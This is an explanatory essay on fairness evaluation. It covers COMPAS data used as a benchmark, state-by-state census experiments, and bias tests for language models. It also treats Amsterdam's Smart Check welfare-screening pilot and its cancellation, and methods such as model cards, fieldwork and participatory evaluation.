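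Suppose group A misses more hearings because its neighbourhoods have few buses. Equal flagging rates would make the court's figures look more like those of a just city, but the defendants would still have trouble getting to court. The court can use the equation to trace the gap to the base rates, but it needs other evidence to find out why they differ and whether it should pay for transport.

The defenders have the stronger case when someone uses a formula to examine an institution, because an unmeasured disparity is easy to deny. Selbst and colleagues have the stronger case when a company uses a formula to certify a product as fair, because the result can depend on which formula is used. COMPAS, for example, would have passed a test based on precision but failed one based on false positive rates.

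### A court dataset that became a benchmark

ProPublica published its data, and researchers began using it to test new fairness methods. By 2019 it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. A method that reduced the racial gap in the Broward County data could then seem to make courts fairer.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object to this use of the data. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also helped write the paper on the abstraction traps. They are mainly concerned that the reference answers are unreliable in ways related to race. The data record arrests rather than crimes. The two-year window also includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, although a pretrial score should concern only the period before then. The inputs, too, can mean different things for different groups. Bao and colleagues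 quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man there but indicated little about a Black man, because the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things.

Unreliable outcome records can mislead a fairness test. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 30 in each group commit a new crime. A model flags 30 people in each group, 20 of them correctly, so its actual false positive rate is 10/70, or 14.3%, in both. The police arrest all the offenders in the first group but only half of those in the second. In the second group's records, ten of the model's correct flags look like false alarms, so its false positive rate appears to be 20/85, or 23.5%. A researcher who closed this apparent gap by flagging fewer people in the second group would create a real disparity that disadvantages the more heavily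 policed first group.

Some researchers also misunderstood what the data described. *It's COMPASlicated* describes several manuscripts, reviewed by one of its authors, that treated a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because "high risk" was the positive label in the dataset. Other papers counted a grant of bail as the good outcome, although many defendants can't afford to pay it and stay in jail.

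Bao and colleagues blame the publishing system for much of this. A conference may reject a paper that leaves out a dataset its reviewers expect. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment when replying to reviewers, which leaves no time to learn how a court works. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms of the COMPAS data but still reports results on them, with a warning, so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the data with drawing attention to fairness but doubts their value as an all-purpose benchmark.

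Results may not be stable even within one dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that each group's error rates varied radically between individual models trained on the COMPAS data. Most fairness papers choose among a handful of such models, so a reported gap may partly reflect luck. Combining the predictions of many models produced a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8% to 3%, with accuracy as good as the best earlier results. This does not refute ProPublica, which examined the scores COMPAS actually gave. The metrics also still conflict, because if base rates differ and false positive rates are nearly equal, precision or recall must differ.

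A result from one court may not apply in another, even if both use similar labels. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Under the instructions for the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Wisconsin trial, courts should never use it to recommend detention. But when Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015, defendants with the highest score received a recommendation of detention.

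Bao and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon court data. They recommend simulated data for researchers who only need to demonstrate a method, and suggest that those who want to change what courts do work with criminal-justice researchers. They also think mathematicians could usefully check whether a fairness method still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong.

### Fifty states and five years

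Ding and colleagues directly tested whether fairness results from one place hold in another. They began with Adult, the 1994 census dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. Its $50,000 income cutoff makes models' accuracy misleadingly high for women and Black people. They traced the original survey, rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, and repeated standard experiments with cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000.

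The choice of income cutoff changed the conclusions. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. With a cutoff near $25,000, making the model pick equal shares of each group reduced accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. A researcher who used only the standard $50,000 cutoff could conclude that fairness barely reduces accuracy, when that result depended on a cutoff chosen in the 1990s for another purpose.

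Ding and colleagues then built five prediction tasks from newer census surveys, including income, employment and health insurance. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. On the income task, they measured the gap between the shares of white and Black people whom a model predicted to be high earners.

The same fairness method worked very differently from state to state. One method, which rewrites the data before training, reduced the gap between groups by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Another, which sets a separate cutoff for each group, reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and the gap could each rise or fall. A model that picked equal shares of both groups in the state where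 it was trained often failed to do so in other states.

Even within one country, a developer has to decide where to apply the method:

| | One national model | A separate model for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before adjustment | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Gap before adjustment | 17.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Accuracy with separate cutoffs for each group | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Gap with separate cutoffs for each group | 0.3 points | −0.6 points |

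Separate state models were more accurate, and separate cutoffs nearly eliminated the national gap either way. However, the national gap can be close to zero even when individual states have large gaps, if those gaps cancel out.

Fairness results did carry over across years. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between groups barely changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues found this surprising and did not settle on an explanation.

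The stability over time weakens any claim that fairness results never transfer. But four years of stable census data can't rule out the ripple effect trap, because nobody used these models to make decisions. Census respondents therefore had no reason to change their behaviour, whereas judges, police and defendants might change theirs after a court adopts a score.

The differences between states are stronger evidence for the portability trap than they may seem. Selbst and colleagues worried mainly about laws, institutions and local concerns. The census experiment left these out, yet the states' statistics alone differed enough to change the results.

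Hardt, a co-author of the study, also found that accuracy rankings of image models carry over between datasets. Rankings of fairness methods may carry over too. Ding and colleagues conjecture that no other method will beat separate cutoffs for each group on any of their datasets, because good models already come close to the lowest error the data allow. If they are right, a developer could use a benchmark to choose which method to try first, but not to predict how large a gap would remain in a particular state.

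### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

A chatbot can write stories, advise on the law and assess job applicants, so a fairness result may have to hold across very different uses. Developers often rely on short bias tests built from artificial sentences. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call these "trick tests" and check whether their results match those of tests that resemble ordinary use.

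The tests measured the association between gender and occupation. One short test gives the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is. Another gives the model an opening such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next. In the realistic tests, the model wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English. Each test covered 40 occupations, and the models wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task.

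Lum and colleagues applied the same three metrics to both kinds of test. If m is the share of texts about men for one occupation and f is the share about women, then

neutrality gap = average of |m − f| over all occupations

skew = average of (m − f) over all occupations

The third metric, stereotyping, is the share of texts that match the usual gender of an occupation minus the share that go against it. Suppose a model writes 90% of engineers as men and 90% of nurses as women. Its skew is zero because the two imbalances cancel, but its neutrality gap and stereotyping score are both 0.8. Even for this one kind of bias, a model can look fair under one formula and biased under another.

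The short tests did not identify the least biased model in realistic use. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of a realistic task and a metric, whereas picking one of the three models at random would be right in three on average. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. Results from the realistic tests also largely disagreed, so a good result on bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result on passages for language learners.

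The study tested only seven models from two families, all far older than the models people use now. It covers one kind of bias, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. They also assumed that biased stories harm children and did not measure any harm. The results put the burden of proof on a developer who offers a short test as evidence about a product, but they don't show that short tests are useless for every model or bias. Rerunning the comparison on a new model would take little work, since it needs only generated text and a count of pronouns.

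### When a fair answer treats groups differently

A bias test can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on such a benchmark by ignoring group membership.

Ignoring differences between groups sometimes gives the wrong answer. American law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates for some jobs. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Claude gave the military's fitness requirements for men and women as identical, and they mention the images of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini generated in 2024.

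The benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In the first half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the second half it treats them alike. The first metric, difference awareness, is the share of first-half questions that the model gets right. The second metric penalises a model for distinguishing between groups when it shouldn't. Both are necessary, because a model that always answered "no difference" would get every first-half question wrong and every second-half question right.

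Wang and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that difference awareness is separate from what existing fairness tests measure. Common methods for reducing bias could make difference awareness worse. For example, telling a model to avoid prejudice can lead it to deny factual differences.

Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as the religious make-up of countries or the content of American law. The other four depend on values. One includes questions about whether there should be more effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans in an occupation, and the expected answer can favour the less represented group. People who oppose affirmative action would reject that answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and values and not to average the scores. The questions reveal a fault in older benchmarks, but they can't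 provide a definition of fairness that everyone accepts.

### Models without a fixed purpose

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that none of the main technical definitions of fairness allows a developer to make a general-purpose model fair for every use at once.

The simplest definition of fairness requires that the model have no information about a person's group. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but a language model learns from ordinary text, where such information is common. If a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" removes the reason the trip was easy. Language models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from apparently neutral text.

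Metrics such as equal false positive rates require a known population and a recorded outcome. The invented court has both, but a chatbot that drafts emails in a hundred countries has neither. Removing information to make a system fairer in one use can also make it worse in another. For example, a lender shouldn't consider pregnancy, but a doctor may have to.

Even fair components can combine into an unfair system. Suppose two programs screen 100 job applicants from each of two groups, and each program approves 50 people from each group. An applicant needs both approvals to get an interview. If the programs approve the same 50 people in the first group but opposite halves of the second, the first group gets 50 interviews and the second gets none. Developers often combine models, for instance by having one write instructions for another that generates images.

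"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument, which rests on examples and earlier results rather than a new proof. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that a new definition might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how far a model could satisfy the existing ones. The argument is also much weaker when a model has a specific use. If an employer uses a chatbot to sort applications for one kind of job, there is again a population, a decision and perhaps an outcome, so an auditor can calculate the usual metrics.

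Anthis and colleagues therefore want developers to share information about how people use their models, so that others can build tests for those uses. Because there are too many uses to study by hand, they also suggest that AI systems could generate test questions and judge the answers, though they warn that the judging system would bring its own biases.

Regulators face the same problem. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, although developers of high-risk systems must document performance for the groups on which they intend the system to be used. An international standard describes fair treatment as free from "favoritism or unjust discrimination", which leaves the reader to decide what is unjust. Barr and colleagues offer a flowchart with twelve criteria for choosing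 a metric to suit the setting. New York City's rules on auditing hiring software are more detailed than the European law, but detail is easier to achieve in rules that cover only one kind of decision.

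## Can careful design make a disputed system fair?

In 2019 officials in Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Unlike the makers of a general-purpose chatbot, they were designing for a single decision and a known population, and they had recorded outcomes. They tested the model for bias, consulted experts and welfare recipients, published a description of it and ran a pilot. The city stopped the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that audited the model, writes in its overview *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam had followed every piece of advice in the responsible-AI "playbook", which suggests that good practice was not enough to make the project succeed.

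### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the investigation may delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story that MIT Technology Review produced with two other newsrooms, reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

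Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Officials also wanted to avoid repeating earlier scandals. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the affair in 2021. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

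Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the flag was justified and another investigated. A third, in a different department, made the final decision.

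### Learning from past suspicion

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data had selective labels, and any habit of suspecting one group more than another could pass into the model. The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively.

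The training data also differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate risk in ordinary use. The size of the error follows from

real odds = odds in training × (real odds of the outcome / training odds of the outcome)

Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1 in training but only about 0.10 to 1 in real use, a probability of about 9%. To select applicants whose real probability was 56%, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94.

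### Which errors to share equally

The city wanted every group to bear the same burden of wrongful investigation, so it chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the total number in that group. It rejected equal precision because it judged that measure too concerned with the model's efficiency and not enough with the effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show that the choice mattered.

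| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Precision was the only one of these measures on which Dutch applicants did worse, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often mistaken. The false positive share and the false positive rate point the same way but differ in size, because

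false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group whose applications need no investigation

The figures imply that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. Because of this difference, the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, although the false positive share was 1.3 times as high. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share, a non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistake would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a Dutch one.

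This weakness matters less in ordinary use. If 95% of one group and 91% of another need no investigation, equal shares produce false positive rates that differ by only about 4%. The city's metric was therefore reasonable for live applications but misleading for data in which half the cases were suspect.

### A correction that worked on old applications

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

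The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before adopting a model, and found that the caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating. The team adjusts the remaining cases the opposite way, so each group still adds up to 100. The model is then less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of error.

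On the old applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse still.

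Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That is too strong, because a developer can sometimes narrow two gaps at once by letting recall differ between groups.

### The pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 (accounts give different months between April and August). The system was again biased, but against different people.

| Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag | By nationality | By sex |
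|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not checked for. The model sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

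The low cutoff probably explains the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. It may have happened because the team corrected the model until it looked fair on one set of applications, which was then no longer an independent test, or it may have happened by chance.

Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The relative difference is 22%, but the gap is only two percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points. If the rates were 22% and 18%, the gap would be four points and the typical chance gap would be two, which is stronger evidence of bias.

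This uncertainty may explain why the official account of the pilot is so different. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives better evidence on performance. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists published the totals for each group. This method required trusting the city, which couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. The city could still be right to call the bias analysis inconclusive, since a gap can be visible yet too small to establish with 1,600 cases.

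The accounts also differ on the comparison with caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have avoided this problem.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. He later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The council agreed to the decision the following April. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

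Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. This was realistic, because detecting a two-point gap around an average of 10% takes about 3,600 people in each group, or 7,200 altogether, and another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total close to that. But the model would have wrongly flagged real applicants during that year, and any retraining would have restarted the count.

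The public record of the result is poor. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still repeats the city's claims from before the pilot that the model is better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What welfare recipients thought

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city. Staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council told the city to stop.

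The council objected to the use of year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. It thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control over the city's algorithms. The city dropped age and some other inputs, took more care over personal data, and went ahead with the system.

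The argument about proportionality can be challenged, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt. But removing an input doesn't answer an objection to the whole project. openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development. That is a fair description of how the city chose the inputs, but the recipients had no such influence over whether the pilot took place.

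De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, and saw "too much emotion" in the group. Survey research suggests that officials should be wary of assuming they know recipients' views. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was often faster but wrongly rejected more applicants. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

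| | US study | British study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

Participants in the British study earned money for accurate guesses about the other group, but non-claimants still guessed wrong. The study found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits in the past. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants showed no significant error.

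In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less to accuracy. Their greater reluctance in the other studies may therefore have come less from fear of mistakes than from placing little value on a faster decision.

Telling British participants that a rejected applicant could appeal to a person had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), which links the research to Smart Check, overstates this result as a slight increase in trust. It also describes a "clear divide" between claimants and others, although the difference was a modest six points out of 100.

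The surveys don't establish what people in Amsterdam wanted. Participants judged imaginary programs that decided claims, while Smart Check only selected applications for a closer look. A committee of 15 also can't speak for all the city's roughly 35,000 recipients. But if officials who haven't claimed welfare make the same error as the survey participants, they will overestimate how acceptable a system is to the people it screens. Asking recipients is therefore worthwhile even for officials who sincerely want what is best for them.

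### Evaluation that worked, or a question asked too late

One can read the pilot as a success for evaluation. The city stated its aims in advance, measured the model against them, found that it fell short and withdrew it after a few months. The pilot's results helped to stop the project in 2023, which the Participation Council's arguments had not done in 2022. Harm to applicants was limited, and the city learned that its caseworkers were biased too.

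After stopping the project, Amsterdam went back to the process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal the caseworkers' bias, because an applicant can't easily tell whether a caseworker would have let through a similar application from someone else. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam counted 301 complaints in three years about how staff had treated people. Since 2020 it had recorded only four complaints with the word "discrimination" in the description. The city concedes in the letter that it cannot fully prevent human bias, and announces a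 trial of random checks alongside checks based on suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group really makes mistakes, which the data behind Smart Check could not.

The other reading is that the city should have settled whether to build the model before spending years on it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project had "fundamental" problems that no adjustment could fix. For instance, a model that treated migrants equally on average could still treat migrant women unfairly, or just those in certain neighbourhoods. De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use past data to judge how its residents will behave, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

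City councillors could have debated these questions in 2019, but they learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide, and thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

Dutch judges had already shown that a fraud system can be unacceptable whatever its error rates. Galdón-Clavell notes that in 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, unlawful under the human right to respect for private life, an objection that a bias test can't resolve.

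Both readings are partly right, but they concern different decisions. The city was right to run the pilot before adopting the model, and right not to adopt it on the evidence it had. But it was wrong to treat the recipients' objection to the whole project as advice on how to improve the model. A public debate in 2019 would at least have let the council choose whether to pursue the project. The council might still have approved it, since the caseworkers were biased too and officials had good reasons to want fewer needless investigations.

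### Which traps the case fits

The solutionism trap fits best, because the city designed the model before its elected council or the recipients considered whether to have one. Officials did compare the model with human screening, as Selbst and colleagues recommend, but more help for applicants or simpler rules might also have reduced mistakes.

The case also fits the formalism trap. The team reduced fairness to equal false positive shares and corrected the model only for nationality. That formula could not account for the recipients' objections about privacy and democratic control.

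The city partly avoided the framing trap. It trained employees not to trust the model too readily, had them check every flag, and measured the errors of human screening. But its metric counted all wrongful investigations equally, whether the applicant had to send in one more document or receive a home visit from an investigator.

Smart Check is weak evidence for the other two traps. The portability trap involves moving a model from one institution to another, but Amsterdam built this model for its own applicants. The difference between the training cases and live applications was an ordinary statistical problem that defenders of benchmarks would recognise. The reversal of the bias would be an example of the ripple effect trap only if applicants or staff had changed their behaviour in response to the model. There is no evidence that they had, and a pilot of a few months was too short to show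 much about that.

### What one case can prove

Amsterdam's failure refutes the claim that bias tests, expert advice and an explainable model guarantee a fair result, but it doesn't show that every welfare model will fail. The city tested one model, with subjective labels, a badly set cutoff and a correction for only one characteristic, and another city might avoid all three problems. These weaknesses also make it hard to accept that Amsterdam followed every piece of good advice.

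The Smart Check case cannot show how often careful projects fail. Galdón-Clavell points out that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision from above to give up a harmful system, usually after "calls from below". In Amsterdam the calls came more than a year and a half before the decision. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of incidents. Organisations had dropped 85% of them after deployment, 5% during a pilot and 5% at the proposal stage. Compared with most of these, Amsterdam stopped early. However, the database relies on public reports, so it probably misses many projects that organisations rejected before outsiders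 heard of them. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners about systems they had abandoned.

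## Do the proposed alternatives work?

Amsterdam took the kinds of steps that critics of narrow testing had recommended, such as documentation and consultation. Researchers and regulators have turned each of these steps into a method with its own procedure. A method is worthwhile only if it finds problems that a test score misses and someone acts on them. Most of the methods find such problems, but the evidence that anyone acts on them is much weaker.

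### Model cards and datasheets

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It states what the model is and isn't for, describes the test data, breaks down the scores by group and lists known limits. A datasheet, which Gebru and others had proposed a year earlier, is a similar document for a dataset, with questions about who collected the data, how and why.

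The paper on model cards included a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The scores by age and sex showed that the program was wrong unusually often when it labelled an older man as smiling, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. A card like this takes little work to produce, because the developer already has most of the information.

However, developers often leave out the most useful parts of model cards. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose somewhat. This suggests that people notice the cards,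 but it doesn't show whether the cards help them choose more suitable models.

Some evidence suggests that documentation changes what readers notice. In a 2021 experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers, Karen Boyd found that those who received a datasheet with the training data were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting. The experiment was small, and the participants knew they were being watched.

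Benchmarks need documentation too. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether the developers explain how to interpret the score and whether they name a contact person. At least two reviewers examined each benchmark and had to agree. Most of the benchmarks did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant. Documentation can also become a formality under the scoring rule, because a benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion and 5 for mentioning it without meeting it.

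The usual objection is that developers write their own cards and have little reason to include anything embarrassing. Defenders can reply that a written claim gives outsiders something to check. For example, anyone can compare the claims about Smart Check in Amsterdam's register with what journalists found, but only because someone else had tested the model.

### Watching people at work

Hutchinson and colleagues noticed in their survey that research papers seldom give concrete examples of what a model did. Such examples come from fieldwork, where a researcher watches people use a system in their workplace, interviews them, and notes where the work differs from what the designers expected.

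The best-known case is a 2020 study by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, who observed nurses in eleven Thai clinics using the company's software to screen diabetic patients for eye disease. In laboratory tests, the software had performed about as well as specialists. It could give a result in minutes, while patients sometimes waited weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs.

In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected pictures they thought a person could read. A rejection meant sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could make the patient miss a day's work, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

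An accuracy score usually leaves out such rejections. Suppose the software is right about 95% of the photographs it accepts. If it accepts only 79% of them, then

share of photographs with a right answer = 0.79 × 0.95 = 75%

The fieldwork also showed why photographs failed, and the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed unreadable photographs before anyone had to travel. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a larger study of the software in Thai clinics. The software detected about 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with about 85% for specialists reading the same photographs. The problems Beede and colleagues saw were therefore not a reason to give up on the software.

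In more recent fieldwork, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. At first, 35% to 40% of visits with clinicians who had the tool ended with a serious warning unresolved, about the same share as for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians and gave them feedback on how they used the tool, and the share fell to about 20%. The model's accuracy doesn't explain this change, and no test of the model could have predicted it.

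Fieldwork is slow; Beede and colleagues collected their material over about nine months. Their findings also can't rank one company's software against another's, and people may behave differently when observed. Both studies had the developer's help, and a company that expects bad news can refuse access. A defender of fieldwork would say its purpose is to discover what to measure. Once researchers know that lighting matters, they can count rejected photographs in a hundred clinics without watching anyone.

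### Evaluation with the people affected

In participatory evaluation, the people a system affects help decide what to test and what counts as a good result. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Mahika Phutane and colleagues (2025) examined how well AI models recognise hostility towards disabled people. They collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and had language models, toxicity classifiers and 190 participants rate them. The participants also judged the models' explanations.

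The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. The models' explanations lacked nuance, contained wrong assumptions about disability and struck participants as judgmental. A conventional benchmark could have missed all of this, because its reference answers usually come from annotators who may have no experience of disability. If the annotators and the model underrate the same insults, the model's errors count as correct.

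The study needed only a few hundred people's time and no special access to a company. Participation was limited, since people judged comments and explanations but had no control over what a social media company would do with the results.

Mona Sloane and colleagues made this criticism more generally in their 2020 paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people so that it can claim their support, or uses their unpaid labour to improve its product. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, made a similar complaint in 1969, when she ranked kinds of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder. Consultation was in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, and only the top three rungs gave citizens real power. The Amsterdam recipients' council was also in the middle, because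 officials could overrule its advice to stop.

Weak participation can be better than none because it can reveal errors that experts overlook, as it did in Phutane and colleagues' study, but it doesn't resolve the objection about power. Giving participants control of something the developer needs addresses that objection better. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech from its community and decides who may use them to build speech software. A company that wants the recordings has to accept the broadcaster's terms. Welfare recipients and defendants rarely have anything comparable to withhold, so they would need a legal right to refuse.

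### Three layers of evaluation

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a broader plan in 2023. They divide evaluation into three layers:

- Capability: what the system produces when someone tests it alone
- Human interaction: what happens to people who use it
- Systemic impact: what happens to institutions, the economy and the environment when many people use it

For a medical chatbot, an evaluator could check whether its advice is correct, whether patients who read it do the right thing, and whether clinics become more or less crowded. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety tests for generative AI measured only capability, the first of these.

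Evaluators can use the layers to state what a result covers. The randomised study of chatbots with members of the public was at the interaction layer, and tests at the capability layer could not have produced its results. Stevenson's study of Kentucky's courts was at the systemic layer, and it was not possible until several years of court records were available.

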